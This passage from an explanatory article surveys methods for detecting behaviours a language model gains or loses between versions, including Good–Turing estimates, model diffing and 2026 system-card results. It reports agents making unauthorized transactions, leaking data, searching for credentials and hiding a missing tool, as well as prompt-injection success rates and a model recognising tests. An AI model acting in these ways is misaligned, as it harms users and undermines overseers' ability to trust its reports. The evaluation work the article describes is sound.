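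When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The estimates are useful for events that the original sample barely contained, but they depend on only ten prompts and assume that future prompts resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test wanted behaviors, but the same calculation could indicate whether any of 100,000 prompts would still bring out a behavior that seems to have vanished, though a single such prompt would be little help to users who send the others.

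### Finding losses that nobody listed

All these methods start from a list. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much a list leaves out, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works for species in a survey and for kinds of replies. If an evaluator sorts n outputs into kinds, and f₁ of those kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next output is of an unseen kind is about f₁/n.

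Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 of the old model's replies and finds 30 kinds that appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a list based on this sample will miss behaviors that together make up about 3% of the model's replies. If a sample of the same size from the new model has only ten such kinds, the estimate falls to 1%, so the new model probably has less rare behavior. But the lost replies could be errors or valuable minority views. The estimate is itself an aggregate metric, and it also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the replies.

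An evaluator can find out which kinds of reply have declined by pooling both models' replies to the same prompts, grouping similar ones, and counting how many in each group came from each model. A group with 30 replies from the old model and 4 from the new one is a possible loss. Among hundreds of groups, some will differ this much by chance, so the evaluator needs fresh replies to test the possible losses.

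Some recent methods group the differences between replies instead of the replies themselves. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar differences and summarizes each group in a sentence. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a similar comparison that looks for properties present in one model's reply and absent from all the other models' replies. An evaluator could use this comparison to look for lost behaviors by comparing one reply from the old model with several from the new one.

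Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add a statistical test. Their method has five steps:

1. Group prompts by topic and have both models answer them.
2. For each topic, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the models differ.
3. Show a second language model this description and a new answer, without revealing which model wrote it, and ask it to score which model the answer resembles.
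4. Keep the description if these scores separate the two models better than chance would.
5. Correct for the number of descriptions tested, so that on average no more than 5% of those kept are false alarms.

They first checked the method on known changes by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. In every run, at least one description matched the hidden personality, even though the prompts were about other traits. The method also found changes that a standard test of yes-or-no personality questions had missed. After researchers edited ten facts in a small Llama model, its scores on that test hardly changed, but its longer answers often drifted to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, which matched the subjects of some of the edited facts.

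Another of their cases is closer to the loss of a wanted behavior. The model was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. When asked to complete sentences about real people and subjects, it was more likely than the original to leave a blank or give a vague answer instead of a concrete fact. About 10 of the 50 descriptions from these prompts passed the test, although the effect was mild. None of the 135 from the personality prompts did, so an evaluator who had used only those prompts would have found no side effects.

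Generating and testing a description cost about $0.09, so the 200 descriptions for one comparison cost about $18. But Pope and colleagues warn that their method examines typical replies and may miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues' automated audit has similar limits. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but they note that this is only one behavior, and a relatively common one. They set their detection threshold at about three in 100,000 replies.

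### Incomplete lists, known tests and cost

The most serious objection to testing behaviors one by one is that the list will never be complete. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that it can't predict every problem and that real use will reveal some of them. Discovery methods help add missing common behaviors to the list, but a behavior that is both rare and unlisted can still vanish unnoticed, and no method described here solves that. An aggregate score can warn of such a loss only if the loss is large enough to change the score.

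A second problem is that developers may train on a published test, and the model may learn only the test questions. Such training can still help users if the model really learns the behavior, such as admitting ignorance. Shi and colleagues, for example, restored refusals by adding unanswerable problems to the training data. To check that a model has learned more than the questions, evaluators can publish the target behavior but keep the prompts private, or write new prompts after training ends. OpenAI wrote new prompts after training for some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. In its tests of resistance to malicious prompts, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data.

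A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This gives evaluators another reason to use real conversations where they can, although it doesn't show that the model changes its behavior when it detects a test.

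The work also grows with the list. With 200 behaviors, 2,700 outputs per model and separate prompts for each behavior, comparing two models requires about 1.1 million outputs. If one set of ordinary prompts can serve for every behavior, 5,400 outputs are enough, but the judge still has to make 1.1 million decisions. Targeted prompts can reduce the number of decisions too. If they raise each behavior's rate to 20% in the old model, and the evaluator wants to detect a drop to 2%, about 45,000 outputs are enough for all 200 behaviors. Writing good prompts and labeling examples for that many behaviors would still take people a lot of time, so a shorter list of the most important ones may be better.

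### What the 2026 system cards report

AI companies already publish some results for individual behaviors. The GPT-6 Astra card reports how often models caused particular kinds of harm in simulated office work. The last column of this table shows the results with an added policy on when the model should ask the user for approval. This policy is on by default for users.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with approval policy |
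|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages | 12.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disrupting a service | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Astra improved on Sol in every row. Adding the policy lowered the overall rate further, but data leaks and service disruptions became slightly more common. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, and the table has no intervals. The card gives 95% intervals for some other tests, including one of resistance to malicious prompts.

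A larger comparison in the card comes close to the procedure described above. OpenAI had Sol and Astra continue the same 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, and a monitoring model classified any misbehavior by type and severity. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol 73, a difference too large to be chance. Less serious flags were also less frequent, at 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

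For attacks on the model, the card also reports the worst result over repeated attempts. Across 1,810 prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The average success rate for single attempts would be much lower, but it would be a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker.

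Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), which also covers the related model Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, in the overall alignment assessment. But there were some regressions in its responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the instructions its chat product gives the model, and said it was working on a fix in training. Because instructions could correct them, the regressions were at least partly a matter of default behavior. People who use the model without those instructions would not get the benefit.

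Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one model probes another in simulated situations and a third scores the behavior. According to a third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the audit has 2,300 sessions and produces about 30 separate scores. A later card from Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" in the audit. Readers can't tell from that phrase which scores got worse.

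Most of these tests count behaviors that the companies want to eliminate, but a simple one in the Astra card measures a behavior that users want models to keep. The test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final reply discloses this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra's.
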